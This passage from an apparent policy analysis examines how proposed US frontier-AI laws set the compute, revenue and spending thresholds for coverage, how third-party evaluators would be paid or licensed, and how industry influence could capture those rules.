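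Making it easier to qualify as an evaluator would relieve the shortage but could weaken the reviews. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator with only five possible clients might also lose a fifth of its income if it offended one of them.

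Licensing has its own risk of capture. Stigler's 1971 article also examined licensed occupations, whose members can use the rules to keep out competitors. The first few licensed evaluators, and the large developers that had already hired them, might want the standards for new evaluators to stay very strict.

The framework has some sensible answers to these problems. Regulators could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. A government agency might eventually do some of the work itself, which would help the four developers left without a review if the agency had enough staff. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. A related danger is that auditors could lose their independence from the AI industry. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post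 on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on this every year.

### Five checks

Most of the evidence needed to judge a threshold is in the bill, its earlier versions and the accounts of companies near the cutoff.

| Check | What to compare | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the line? | Each version of the text with what companies asked for | The number comes from one company, and nobody independent has tested it |
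| Who falls just outside it? | The nearest models and companies on both sides | A developer as risky as those inside, especially one that helped write the rule |
| Who can change it? | Powers to raise, lower or replace the measure | Officials can only relax the rule, or changes depend on the firms it covers |
| What does it cost each tier? | Added cost with revenue and training budgets | A small company pays a much larger share for the same risk |
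| Are the reasons public? | The number with the stated danger | Legislators copy a figure from another law without explaining it |

Legislators often need technical advice that only developers can give, so a company's part in the drafting calls for closer scrutiny but doesn't prove capture. That scrutiny is harder when the draft is secret. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on a bipartisan Senate draft that the public couldn't see. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, relaying a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, added that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. This information is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, one company had enough influence to delay a bill before voters could read it.

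A developer with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations, $450 million in AI revenue and $900 million in yearly research spending would fall just outside the framework's line, because it narrowly fails both the revenue and spending tests. In California it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 and would have to report critical incidents. If a federal law used the framework's tests but overrode the state's reporting rules for every developer, this company might not have to report incidents to anyone. That gap would be a serious mistake, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic wrote the line to favour itself, since the gap would help a competitor.

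The power to correct such a mistake varies widely. Anthropic's framework calls for an agency to review the tests at least once a year, though Bullock found almost no rulemaking power in the draft. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that under a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Requiring a vote protects companies from sudden changes by officials, but it also gives lobbyists a chance to block every correction.

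Companies and legislators have explained their numbers least of all. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) observed that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law set out how it would displace state laws but left its thresholds undefined. Anthropic gave figures and said they reflected its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. But it didn't explain why that meant 10^25 operations rather than 10^26, or why its revenue threshold was five times higher than the year before. A legislature that adopted these numbers could list the models and companies on each side of the threshold, with the expected cost for each tier, so that outsiders could check whether the threshold matched its purpose.
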